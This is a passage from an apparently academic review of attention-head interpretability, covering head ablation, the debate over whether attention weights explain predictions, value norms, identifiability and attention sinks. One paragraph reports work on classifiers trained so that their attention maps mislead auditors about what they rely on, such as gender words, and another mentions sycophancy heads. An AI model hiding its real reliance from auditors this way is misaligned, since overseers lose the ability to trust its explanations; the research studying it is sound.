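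The count depends on that threshold, and patching one head at a time misses backup heads, which Che and colleagues acknowledge are common. Still, other studies also find the effect concentrated in few heads. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), most heads of the language models had little or no effect on the answer when patched individually. Patching a few top-ranked heads together recovered most of the effect, while patching the same number of random heads did almost nothing. In *RECAP* (2026), Kang, Luo and colleagues report a similar concentration for the moments when a vision-language model attends to the image again during a long chain of reasoning.

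Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, show how much such findings depend on the experiment's design. They asked ten models to name the main object in a photograph and blocked individual heads from passing on image information. By this measure, individual heads mattered little in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where for 80% of the images no single head accounted for more than 5% of the change in the answer's logit.

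They then blocked many different groups of heads and fitted a linear regression that predicts the logit from which heads are intact. Each coefficient estimates one head's contribution to the logit. In every model, the regression explained more than 77% of the variation on average, so most of the effect of blocking heads could be treated as a sum over individual heads.

Kim and colleagues used the coefficients to find how many heads must be switched on, with all others blocked, to bring the logit to 80% of its normal level, and how many must be blocked, with all others intact, to push it below 20%. The second number was much larger, and the gap grew with model size. A small group of heads can be enough for a behaviour even when many others can also support it, so "few heads" fairly describes only the first number.

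Removing several heads together can also have less effect than the sum of their separate removals. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examines heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Removing six top heads together had only 17% to 24% of the summed effect. The paper concludes that the heads compensate for each other, but in that case removing them together should do much more damage than the harmless single removals would suggest. The smaller joint effect fits better with heads that form successive steps of one process, which the first removal already interrupts, or with removals that shift the output in opposite directions.

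A head can be important for a task without being specific to it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) calls a head task-specific only if removing it badly hurts one task and barely affects unrelated ones. Many counts of important heads are based only on the first condition. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the most important components for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B and found three heads on all six lists. One of them attends broadly to the body of the prompt, with 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems and 47% on the names in a task about people. Someone who studied only addition could easily mistake it for an arithmetic head.

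### When the two checks disagree

Kovaleva and colleagues applied both checks to the same heads. In 473 sentences labelled for meaning, they looked for heads that link a word with the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" with "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Two of BERT's 144 heads had average weights for these links above the 99th percentile. They then disabled heads in fine-tuned models by making the attention uniform, so that each disabled head still wrote an average of the values. Disabling either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any task they tried.

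This shows that the heads were not needed for those tasks, which included judging paraphrases and the sentiment of film reviews. BERT may still use them, since the tasks may not require the information they carry and other heads may supply it. Disabling some heads raised accuracy by up to 1.2 points, but this is the largest of 144 changes, so it will partly reflect chance.

Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020), in *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, tested whether a head's attention pattern was related to its surviving pruning. They fine-tuned BERT on nine tasks, five times each with different random starting values, and pruned heads and MLPs while the model kept 90% of its performance. The correlation between surviving all five runs and having a heterogeneous pattern was 0.015, or practically none. The surviving heads also varied a lot from run to run, probably because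 most heads had similarly low importance scores, so the choice among them was close to arbitrary.

This seems to contradict Voita and colleagues, who found that specialised heads survived longest. The conflict arises partly because the two papers label heads differently. Voita and colleagues count attention to a neighbouring word as a specialised function, whereas Prasanna and colleagues put it outside the heterogeneous class and note that many of their important heads had such diagonal patterns. The tasks also differ, since translation needs more of the sentence's structure than many classification tasks do, and Prasanna and colleagues suspect that their tasks were easy.

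Conversely, a head can be important even if its attention pattern is unremarkable. *Gotta Catch them all* describes a head in layer 30 that stood out only when it was ablated. It did not stand out on any of six summary measures, including the spread of its attention and the size of its output. Kim and colleagues likewise found that heads that placed more weight on the image did not necessarily contribute more to naming the object.

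Published lists of important heads may make this mismatch look rarer than it is. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) took Pythia models that had not yet acquired an ability, inserted one head's attention pattern from later in training, and ranked heads by how much this changed the probability of the correct token. Many of the top heads merely attended to the first token. The study excluded these to focus on heads with interpretable behaviour, so the remaining heads have readable patterns partly because they were selected that way.

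## Experiments on attention weights as explanations

Removing a head shows whether a model still performs well without it. People who present an attention map usually make a narrower claim, that the model gave a particular output because of the words with large weights. Two 2019 papers with nearly opposite titles tested that claim, and much of the later work on the question builds on them.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

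*Is Attention Explanation?*, a review of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, treats an explanation's faithfulness to the model and its plausibility to the model's users as separate properties, and an explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose a classifier labels a film review negative, and its attention map highlights "waste" in "what a waste of time". Most readers would accept that word as the reason for the label. If the label actually depends on the length of the review, the map is plausible but unfaithful. Few readers would be convinced by a map that highlights a full stop, yet it could be faithful if the model had gathered information about the whole sentence at that position. Since people's judgements can establish only plausibility, testing faithfulness requires comparing the map with how the model behaves.

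Bibal and colleagues also distinguish local explanations, which concern one decision, from global ones, which describe a model in general. A finding that some BERT head links verbs with their objects is a global explanation. The 2019 dispute was mainly about local explanations.

### Comparing weights with word importance

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions faithfully, they should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction.

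Their models were much simpler than transformers. An encoder turns the words of a text into vectors $h_t$, a single attention layer assigns each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and a final layer makes the prediction from the weighted sum. For a yes-or-no task, the predicted probability is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\!\left(\theta \cdot \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\right)$$

where θ is a learned vector and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so that each $h_t$ can contain information from every word. For contrast, Jain and Wallace also used an "average" encoder, which processes each word without access to the others.

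The experiments measured a word's importance in two ways. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a small change in the word's input while the attention weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted.

They compared each measure with the attention weights using Kendall's τ, which checks whether the measure and the weights rank each pair of words in the same order. It equals the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement, so 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. At a τ of 0.37, the two rankings agree on a little over two thirds of the pairs. At 0.1, they agree on 55%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The table gives averages for some of the datasets, with a range where the classes differ.

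| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| SNLI (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

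The agreement is modest at best with the recurrent encoder. Jain and Wallace suspected that this encoder was the cause, because it computes attention from vectors that already mix many words, while an attention map shows each weight as if it belonged to a single word.

The higher values in the last column are partly a result of how the comparison is made. When $h_t$ depends only on word *t* and the weights stay fixed, the gradient for that word contains $\alpha_t$ as a factor, so a larger weight raises the measured importance. However, attention also agreed much better with leave-one-out under the averaging encoder, by about 0.375 on average, even though leave-one-out does not hold the weights fixed.

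A low τ could also come from noise, because a long review contains many irrelevant words whose order in either ranking is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace conceded this, but pointed out that the same noise should also reduce the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. On all datasets except SNLI, those two measures agreed with each other considerably better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace did not rule out that attention agrees well with the other measures on the few most important words.

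### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace then kept the trained model's word vectors and final layer, and replaced only the attention weights. The comparison requires one measure of how much the prediction changes and another of how much the new weights differ from the originals.

For predictions they used the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{c}\left|\hat{y}_{1,c} - \hat{y}_{2,c}\right|$$

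The sum runs over the possible answers *c*. With two answers, the TVD is the absolute change in the probability of either. If the probability of "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.88, the TVD is 0.02.

For weights they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set of weights with the average of the two:

$$\text{JSD}(\alpha,\beta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\alpha\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(\beta\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(\alpha+\beta)$$

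Here KL(*p*‖*q*) is the sum of $p_t \ln(p_t/q_t)$ over all words. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 when the two sets of weights are identical and reaches its maximum of about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, when no word has weight in both sets.

The weights can change a lot without affecting the prediction. By the formula for $\hat{y}$, each word affects the prediction only through its weight times $\theta \cdot h_t$. Suppose $\theta \cdot h_t$ is 3, 3 and 0 for the three words of a text. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give a sum of 2.7 and a probability of about 0.94. If the first two words swap weights, a map would highlight the second word instead of the first, but the sum would still be 2.7. The TVD between the two predictions is therefore 0, while the JSD between the two sets of weights is 0.31, nearly half its maximum.

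A recurrent encoder makes such cases likely because it can spread the same information over many positions. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), as summarised by Bibal and colleagues, concluded that all the input words of a recurrent classifier have roughly the same influence on its prediction, and gave this as one reason attention weights are not faithful explanations.

Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. For many texts, the median change was small even when a single word had received most of the attention. They then searched, for each text, for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the TVD within 0.01 for classification or 0.05 for question answering. The search often found weights with a JSD from the originals close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste"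 and the new ones emphasised "was", but the model gave the review the same 1% probability of being positive.

The main exception was recognising diabetes in hospital records, where changing the weights did change the prediction if the record led to a diagnosis. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few words are nearly conclusive evidence in such records, and that the prediction drops when the model does not attend to them.

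### The reply by Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing and objected only to the experiments with replaced weights. Training adjusts the attention layer together with the rest of the model, so weights inserted from outside may not be ones that any trained model would produce. Jain and Wallace also searched for replacement weights separately for each text. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, the search could vary 179 weights and had to keep only one number, the prediction, constant.

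Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that an explanation need not be the only one. If two sentences in a review each suffice to show that the critic hated the film, pointing to either is a reasonable explanation. This argument is a good defence of plausible explanations but a weaker defence of faithful ones. They accepted that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, the weights do not show how it gets from input to output.

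Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests, the first of which checks whether a task needs attention at all. They retrained the recurrent model with the same fixed weight on every word. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, fell only from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups and from 0.964 to 0.960 on a set of news articles. They dropped both datasets, since weights that a model hardly needs cannot explain much. Dropping 20 Newsgroups matters for Jain and Wallace's case because their lowest correlations came from it. But on the other news dataset, attention weights had correlations of 0.35 to 0.42 with gradients, so an unnecessary attention layer does not by itself explain a very low τ.

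Next they trained the same model eight times from different random starting values, to see how much the weights vary when nobody tries to change them. On SST, a set of short film-review excerpts, the weights were surprisingly stable. For hospital records of patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between runs, so the divergent weights that Jain and Wallace found for those records are less remarkable.

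The third test used the trained weights in a simpler network that processes each word separately. If the weights are arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table shows F1 scores for the recurrent model and for the simpler network with weights from different sources.

| Model and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
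| Recurrent, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from an adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the simple network performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the weights are faithful to the recurrent model's reasoning, since a word can be useful to the simple network even if the recurrent model did not rely on it.

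The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to imitate the original's predictions with different weights, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where *b* is the original model, *a* is the adversary and λ determines how strongly training rewards a difference in weights. Unlike the separate searches, this has to work with one set of parameters for all texts. Even so, on each of the four datasets they found an adversary with an average JSD above 0.4 and practically the same F1 score as the original. Jain and Wallace had exaggerated how freely the weights can change, but their basic claim held up.

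The adversarial weights were poor guides for the simple network on every dataset except Anemia, where most examples are positive and a few words tend to be decisive. The Diabetes score of 0.503 is harder to interpret because the weights came from a worse model. At the λ used in this test, 0.001, the adversary's own F1 score had already dropped to 0.690. IMDB gives clearer evidence, since the adversary itself scored 0.905, matching the original model, but its weights brought the simple network only to 0.700.

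The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Trained weights are not arbitrary, since they pick out words that help with the task, but another model can make almost the same predictions with very different weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that this should concern anyone who wants one true, faithful explanation from an attention map.

### Erased weights, misleading models and human users

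Serrano and Smith (2019) tested the most important items directly, which avoids the noise from long lists of irrelevant words. They worked with topic classifiers that apply attention first to words and then to sentences. According to Bibal and colleagues, removing the items ranked highest by attention changed the classifier's decision less often than removing those ranked highest by gradients. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, summarise the same work as showing that a weight predicts the effect of setting it to zero, but that gradients predict it better.

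Wiegreffe and Pinter built their adversary for research, but a developer might build one to hide what a model relies on. Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained text classifiers whose attention weights mislead people about what the predictions depend on. Their models included BERT, so the problem extends to transformers. An auditor who receives only a model's attention maps therefore cannot rule out that the model relies on words it should ignore, such as those that reveal a person's gender.

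Attention weights are not always plausible either. Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), also covered in the review, found that recurrent models gave significant attention to punctuation on several datasets.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, tested whether explanations help people predict which images a bird classifier will get right. They divided 180 participants into nine groups. Eight groups each saw a different kind of explanation for the classifier's decisions, and the ninth saw only the decisions. The five groups that saw heat maps over the image did not do significantly better than the ninth group. Explanations expressed in concepts such as stripes did help, as did explanations that showed how the image would have to change for the classifier to give a different answer.

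Despite the title, none of the heat maps displayed attention weights. The classifier, VGG-16, is a convolutional network, and the maps came from methods such as Grad-CAM, which uses gradients, and LIME, which covers parts of the image. The result is a reason for caution about heat maps in general, including those an attention head would produce. It leaves open whether readers of text would do better with maps of attention weights.

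### From recurrent networks to transformers

Jain and Wallace, like Wiegreffe and Pinter, worked with a single attention layer that gives each text one set of weights and passes its result straight to the classifier. A transformer has hundreds of heads, and other components change a head's output before it affects the prediction, so neither pair's results carry over directly. Anyone searching for alternative weights would have to decide which heads to change, and any change in an early layer would also alter the weights in later ones. A researcher using Wiegreffe and Pinter's simple network would first have to choose or combine heads, because it takes one set of weights for each text.

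One of Jain and Wallace's findings probably does apply to transformers, because they also mix information between positions. According to *LLMs Explain't* (2026), as depth increases, this mixing quickly makes it less clear which word a vector represents.

How well attention weights explain a model's output may also depend on the type of task and the formula for attention. Bibal and colleagues cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who argued that attention over a single text in a recurrent classifier only gates each word, so its weights explain little. The 2019 study found that this does not hold for transformers or for tasks with a second text, such as translation.

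*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang, 2022) compared attention formulas by estimating how much information each word's vector contains about the model's output. With a BiLSTM encoder and additive attention, an older formula that uses a small network instead of a dot product, more informative vectors consistently received larger weights. Weights from the scaled dot product that transformers use matched this information less closely, whereas Jain and Wallace had found the two formulas generally comparable in their tests. Wen and colleagues compared the weights with vectors that already mix several words, so their result does not conflict with the low correlations for individual words.

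### Tests on decoder language models

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attention weights as explanations for language models that generate text. Their attention-based method ranks the input words by their attention weights in the last layer. In the deletion test, they removed words in steps of 5%, starting with the highest-ranked, and scored the ranking by how readily the model's answer changed. A higher score means that the answer depended more on the highly ranked words.

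The tasks were to judge the sentiment of film reviews (IMDB and SST-2) and to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ). DeepLIFT, a gradient-based method, traces changes in the output back to the input.

| Model and task | Last-layer attention | DeepLIFT | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, IMDB | 0.257 | 0.196 | 0.177 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.331 | 0.305 | 0.287 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 0.239 | 0.296 | 0.229 |
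| Mistral-7B, IMDB | 0.272 | 0.197 | 0.189 |
| Mistral-7B, SST-2 | 0.355 | 0.282 | 0.290 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | 0.278 | 0.304 | 0.234 |

For sentiment, attention clearly beats the gradient method, which is surprising given the results on recurrent networks. For questions about a passage, it does worse than DeepLIFT, and with Llama it is barely better than chance. This may be because a few strong words often determine the sentiment of a review, while answering a question requires combining several parts of a passage over many layers, and the last layer's weights may no longer reflect this combination.

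Removing whole words produces texts unlike those the model saw in training. Huang and Chan therefore also used softer tests, which set each word's embedding to zero with a probability that depends on the word's score. In the earlier version of these tests, a method that gave words higher scores overall also kept more of them, which makes that version's rankings of methods unreliable. On IMDB reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average and attention kept 17. Random scores then got 0.132 for preserving the model's output and attention got 0.052, mostly because random scores kept more of the review.

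Huang and Chan corrected this by rescaling the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. On the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, attention then had the best average of all eight methods for identifying words that are enough to preserve the output, at 0.619 against 0.510 for random scores. For identifying words whose removal changes the output, attention came second at 0.416, just behind Huang and Chan's own method, which combines attention with gradients and scored 0.420. Random scores reached 0.377, and three of the gradient methods did slightly worse.

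Removing words also makes the model redistribute its attention among the remaining ones. Huang and Chan prevented this in the two smaller models by fixing all attention weights at their values for the original text. Several methods then consistently outperformed attention, and Huang and Chan concluded that some words receive attention without much effect on the output. However, the gaps were small. At preserving the output, the best gradient method beat attention by less than 0.02 on both models.

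Some researchers believe that articles, prepositions and punctuation help models keep track of context. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of these tokens in every head and layer before the softmax. With the largest constant, the average weight on them rose by 16% to 24% at a distance of five tokens. If the models' use of context depended on this attention, their predictions should have improved. GPT-2 and the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 showed no effect. For OPT-1.3B, gains and losses at different distances roughly cancelled out, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama seemed to get worse.

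Dangal and Shakya took this as evidence that average attention describes a model without controlling its behaviour. The experiment is too weak to establish that. The average weight rose by 24%, but this was only a change from 0.0112 to 0.0139. The Llama experiments used only two random seeds, and Dangal and Shakya did not check whether attention had also shifted at the longer distances where they report no effect on behaviour. Pushing every head in the same direction may also help in some heads and do harm in others.

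### Which uses survive

An attention map alone does not establish why a model gave a particular output. Evidence against using attention maps as explanations comes from both recurrent networks and transformers, and Huang and Chan's results show that the weights can be a good guide for one task but close to useless for another.

Using attention weights to describe a head works better. The claim that a head links verbs with their objects is about where the head attends, so counts over a corpus can confirm it. Bibal and colleagues conclude that attention works best as an explanation in tasks related to syntax, where it gives a global account of what the heads attend to. A map can also suggest which words to remove in an experiment, as long as researchers use the experiment, not the map, to judge whether those words matter. Wiegreffe and Pinter's first two tests are useful checks before showing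 maps to users. There is little point in interpreting a model's attention weights if the model does equally well with uniform weights, or if retraining completely changes the weights it learns.

The weights can also serve as a cheap substitute for removing words, provided that someone has first worked out which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang and colleagues started from the observation that averaging the weights over all heads predicts the effect of removing part of a prompt well for some models and badly for others. Their method, AT2, gives each head its own coefficient. The score for a source *s*, such as a word or a sentence in the prompt, is

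$$w(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the total weight that head *h* in layer ℓ places on the source, averaged over the tokens of the answer. To learn the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, they took 2,000 examples, blocked random parts of each prompt 32 times and fitted the scores to the resulting changes in the probability of the answer.

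In one example, Phi-3.5-mini used a report on an American football game to list the lengths of a kicker's three field goals. One head attended to exactly those three numbers, while others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Averaging over all heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token, but AT2 highlighted the relevant tokens.

On new examples from Phi-3.5-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek, AT2 predicted the effects of removing text more accurately than gradients or average attention did. It did about as well as methods that remove parts of the prompt dozens of times for each new example. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned for the specific task. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to discard the less important passages before a model answered a question, and the answers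 improved.

The test somewhat favours attention, because Cohen-Wang and colleagues removed a source by preventing every head from attending to it. Under that definition, a source that no head attends to can have no effect. AT2's accuracy also depends on coefficients estimated from 64,000 runs of the model, which someone looking at an attention map does not have. A large coefficient means a head's weights help predict which parts of the prompt matter, but it does not show what information the head takes from them.

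## Why the weights alone do not give a head's effect

An attention weight does not reflect the size of the value vector it multiplies. In the earlier three-token example, token 2 gets 79% of the third token's attention but contributes nothing because its value is 0. Token 1 gets 11% and supplies three quarters of the output.

### The size of what a head adds

Values of exactly 0 are rare in real heads, but values of very different sizes are common. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measured the length, or norm, of the vector that each token contributes to a head's output:

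$$\|\alpha_{ij}\, v_j W_O\|$$

For the hand-worked head, this gives 0.32, 0 and 0.11 for the three tokens.

If all the transformed vectors $v_j W_O$ in a head had the same length, the lengths of the weighted vectors would be proportional to the attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the lengths of the transformed vectors in BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. On average, the standard deviation of the lengths within a head was 22% of their mean. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a token with 5% of the attention could contribute more than one with 60%.

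The two measures differ most for [SEP], the marker that BERT places at the end of each text segment. Clark and colleagues had found that many heads attend heavily to [SEP], although changing those weights barely affects BERT's predictions of hidden words. Kobayashi and colleagues explained this by showing that the larger the weight on [SEP], the shorter its transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so [SEP] contributed little despite its large weights. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

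Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones. The correlation between a word's rarity and the length of its vector was 0.75, while rarity and attention weight were almost unrelated (0.06). Words like "the" therefore contribute less to a head's output in BERT, which a plot of the weights would not show.

Kobayashi and colleagues used both the weights and the norms in a German–English translation model to match source words to their translations. With the best layer for each measure, the error rate was 29.8% for weights and 25.0% for norms. Two older programs built for this task had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The layer with the largest average norm was also the best one, which suggests a way to choose a layer without knowing the right answers. But this worked only when they matched source words to the decoder's most recent input word. When they used the word the decoder was about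 to output instead, the same rule picked a layer with an error rate of 83%.

Norms are easy to compute and almost always measure a token's contribution better than weights do, but they do not capture direction. If two tokens contribute (0, 1) and (0, −1), each contribution has a norm of 1, but they sum to zero. A long vector may also point in a direction that no later layer uses.

### Different weights, identical output

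Jain and Wallace searched for alternative attention weights that left a recurrent model's prediction nearly unchanged. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that when the input to a transformer head is long enough, infinitely many sets of attention weights give exactly the same output. The paper calls attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely.

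The proof comes down to counting. Suppose the input has *n* tokens and the head's value vectors have $d_v$ entries. Stack the transformed vectors $v_j W_O$ as the rows of a matrix *T*, so that a row of weights α produces the output α*T*. A change δ to the weights leaves the output as it was if

$$\delta T = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_j \delta_j = 0$$

where the second condition keeps the total at 1. The rows of *T* span at most $d_v$ dimensions, so the first condition imposes at most $d_v$ independent constraints on the *n* entries of δ, and the second adds one more. At least $n - d_v - 1$ independent directions of change remain. The new weights must also be positive. Softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions is allowed.

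Alternative attention weights therefore exist whenever *n* is greater than $d_v + 1$. BERT's heads have 64-dimensional values, so they exist for inputs of 66 tokens or more. Brunner and colleagues note that these alternatives may barely differ from the original weights when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token.

The hand-worked head has three tokens and a $d_v$ of 1, so the weights can change in only one direction without changing their sum or the output. Because the values are 3, 0 and 1, adding any multiple of (1, 2, −3) to the weights does not change the output.

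| Weights of the third token | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed by the head | 0.107 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.43 |
| First alternative | 0.142 | 0.857 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| Second alternative | 0.007 | 0.587 | 0.407 | 0.43 |
| Effective attention | 0.128 | 0 | 0.043 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the output comes from token 1 in the first alternative and from token 3 in the second. Later layers receive only the output, so the model's prediction would be the same in both cases.

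Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, objected that the proof considers only how a head uses its weights and not how it produces them. The weights come from dot products of queries and keys with $d_k$ entries, so the table of scores has rank at most $d_k$. In the hand-worked head, for example, tokens 1 and 3 have the same key, so the head always gives them equal weight and could produce neither alternative without different keys.

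To test the objection, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews and took reviews of 66 to 128 tokens. For each review, they built 1,000 alternative sets of weights that met Brunner's conditions. All of them would have required a score table of full rank, which 64-dimensional queries and keys cannot produce for reviews of this length. This shows that Brunner's construction usually gives weights that the head could never compute. The test doesn't rule out reachable alternatives, because random draws would almost never hit a table of such low rank. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that the weights are more identifiable than Brunner's proof suggests but still not unique in general.

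They also proposed making the value vectors at least as long as the longest input. In their one-layer classifiers, this did not reduce accuracy. With 64-dimensional keys, accuracy on the film reviews rose from 80.3% to 87.7%, though the longer values also gave the model more parameters.

Brunner and colleagues suggested keeping the model as it is and removing the part of the weights that has no effect. They call the remainder effective attention. In the last row of the table, token 2 has an effective weight of 0, as it should. The rows of effective attention need not add up to 1, and some entries may be negative. In BERT, the large weights on [SEP] in the middle layers mostly disappeared in effective attention. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, compared effective attention with the raw weights on several language-understanding tasks. They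 also found that effective attention was less tied to [SEP], and recommend it over the raw weights.

However, effective attention depends oddly on input length. For inputs of up to 64 tokens, BERT's value vectors are normally linearly independent, so effective attention removes nothing and equals the raw weights. In a short sentence, a separator with a tiny value vector would therefore keep its full weight, whereas the norm of its weighted value vector would be close to zero at any length.

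Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted weights that are unique and can still be read as proportions. Their "efficient attention" removes only the component of the weights that affects neither the head's output nor the sum of the weights. They claim that the result is always a probability distribution, but it can contain negative weights. For example, if three tokens have values 1, 0 and −1 and weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention changes the weights to about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

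### Attention sinks

Many heads give most of their attention to a token, called an attention sink, that has little to do with the text. In BERT it is often [SEP]. In causal models it is usually the first token, which is often a special start-of-text marker. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) reports that this marker receives almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

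The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights add up to 1, even when no token is relevant to what the head does. If one token has a value vector near zero, the head can put its weight there and add almost nothing to the residual stream. Researchers call this behaviour a no-op, the programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the start marker. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the start marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's was the longest. The head is therefore inactive by default and has a substantial effect only after an apostrophe.

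*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) includes a proof that a strong sink of this kind must have a small value vector. The reasoning is simple. Suppose the sink *s* receives a weight of 1 − ε and no other value vector is longer than *V*. The other tokens together can then cancel at most ε*V* of what the sink contributes, so the length of the weighted sum $r_i$ satisfies

$$\|r_i\| \ge (1-\varepsilon)\|v_s\| - \varepsilon V$$

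If 90% of the weight is on the sink and the other value vectors have length at most 1, the weighted sum can be shorter than 0.1 only if the sink's value vector is shorter than about 0.22. Measurements agree with this. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), sink tokens consistently have much smaller value vectors than other tokens in models from BERT to Llama.

There is also good evidence that the softmax is responsible for attention sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) considers a task in which a head must act only when a trigger token appears. Any single-layer softmax model that solves the task almost perfectly must place nearly all its attention on a fixed sink at every position without a trigger. A model can solve the task without a sink if it replaces the softmax with a ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and does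 not force the weights to add up to 1. The proof covers only one layer and one artificial task, but results from modified real models also suggest that the softmax is responsible. One variant in the survey adds 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that a head's weights can add up to less than 1. This cut the share of attention on the first token from 65% to 3.3%.

Under a causal mask, the first token is a convenient sink because every later token can attend to it. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) adds that the first token never receives information from other tokens. If this token is always the same marker, its vector in any given layer is the same for every prompt, so it cannot carry information about the text.

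According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), a few early MLPs write very large numbers into a handful of this token's dimensions. Normalisation then makes the token's vector nearly constant across prompts, so its key is nearly constant too. Heads whose queries align with this key develop a sink. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) found that value matrices give little weight to those dimensions, so the large numbers do not produce a large value vector.

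Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also help the model as a whole. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and after many layers the vectors could become too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink slow this down. When they changed one word of a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if they had removed the start marker. Removing the marker puts the model in a state that seldom or never occurred in training, which could account for part of the difference. But they also predicted that larger models would have stronger sinks, and this held within the Llama 3.1 family. Their account is compatible with the no-op explanation, which describes what a sink does in a single head.

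Sinks may sometimes hold information. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that take images and text holds global information that influences the output. In these models, image patches with little content can also be sinks, and unlike a fixed start marker, they could hold information about the particular image. The norm of a sink's contribution is therefore worth checking before ignoring the sink.

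### Tokens mix before a head reads them

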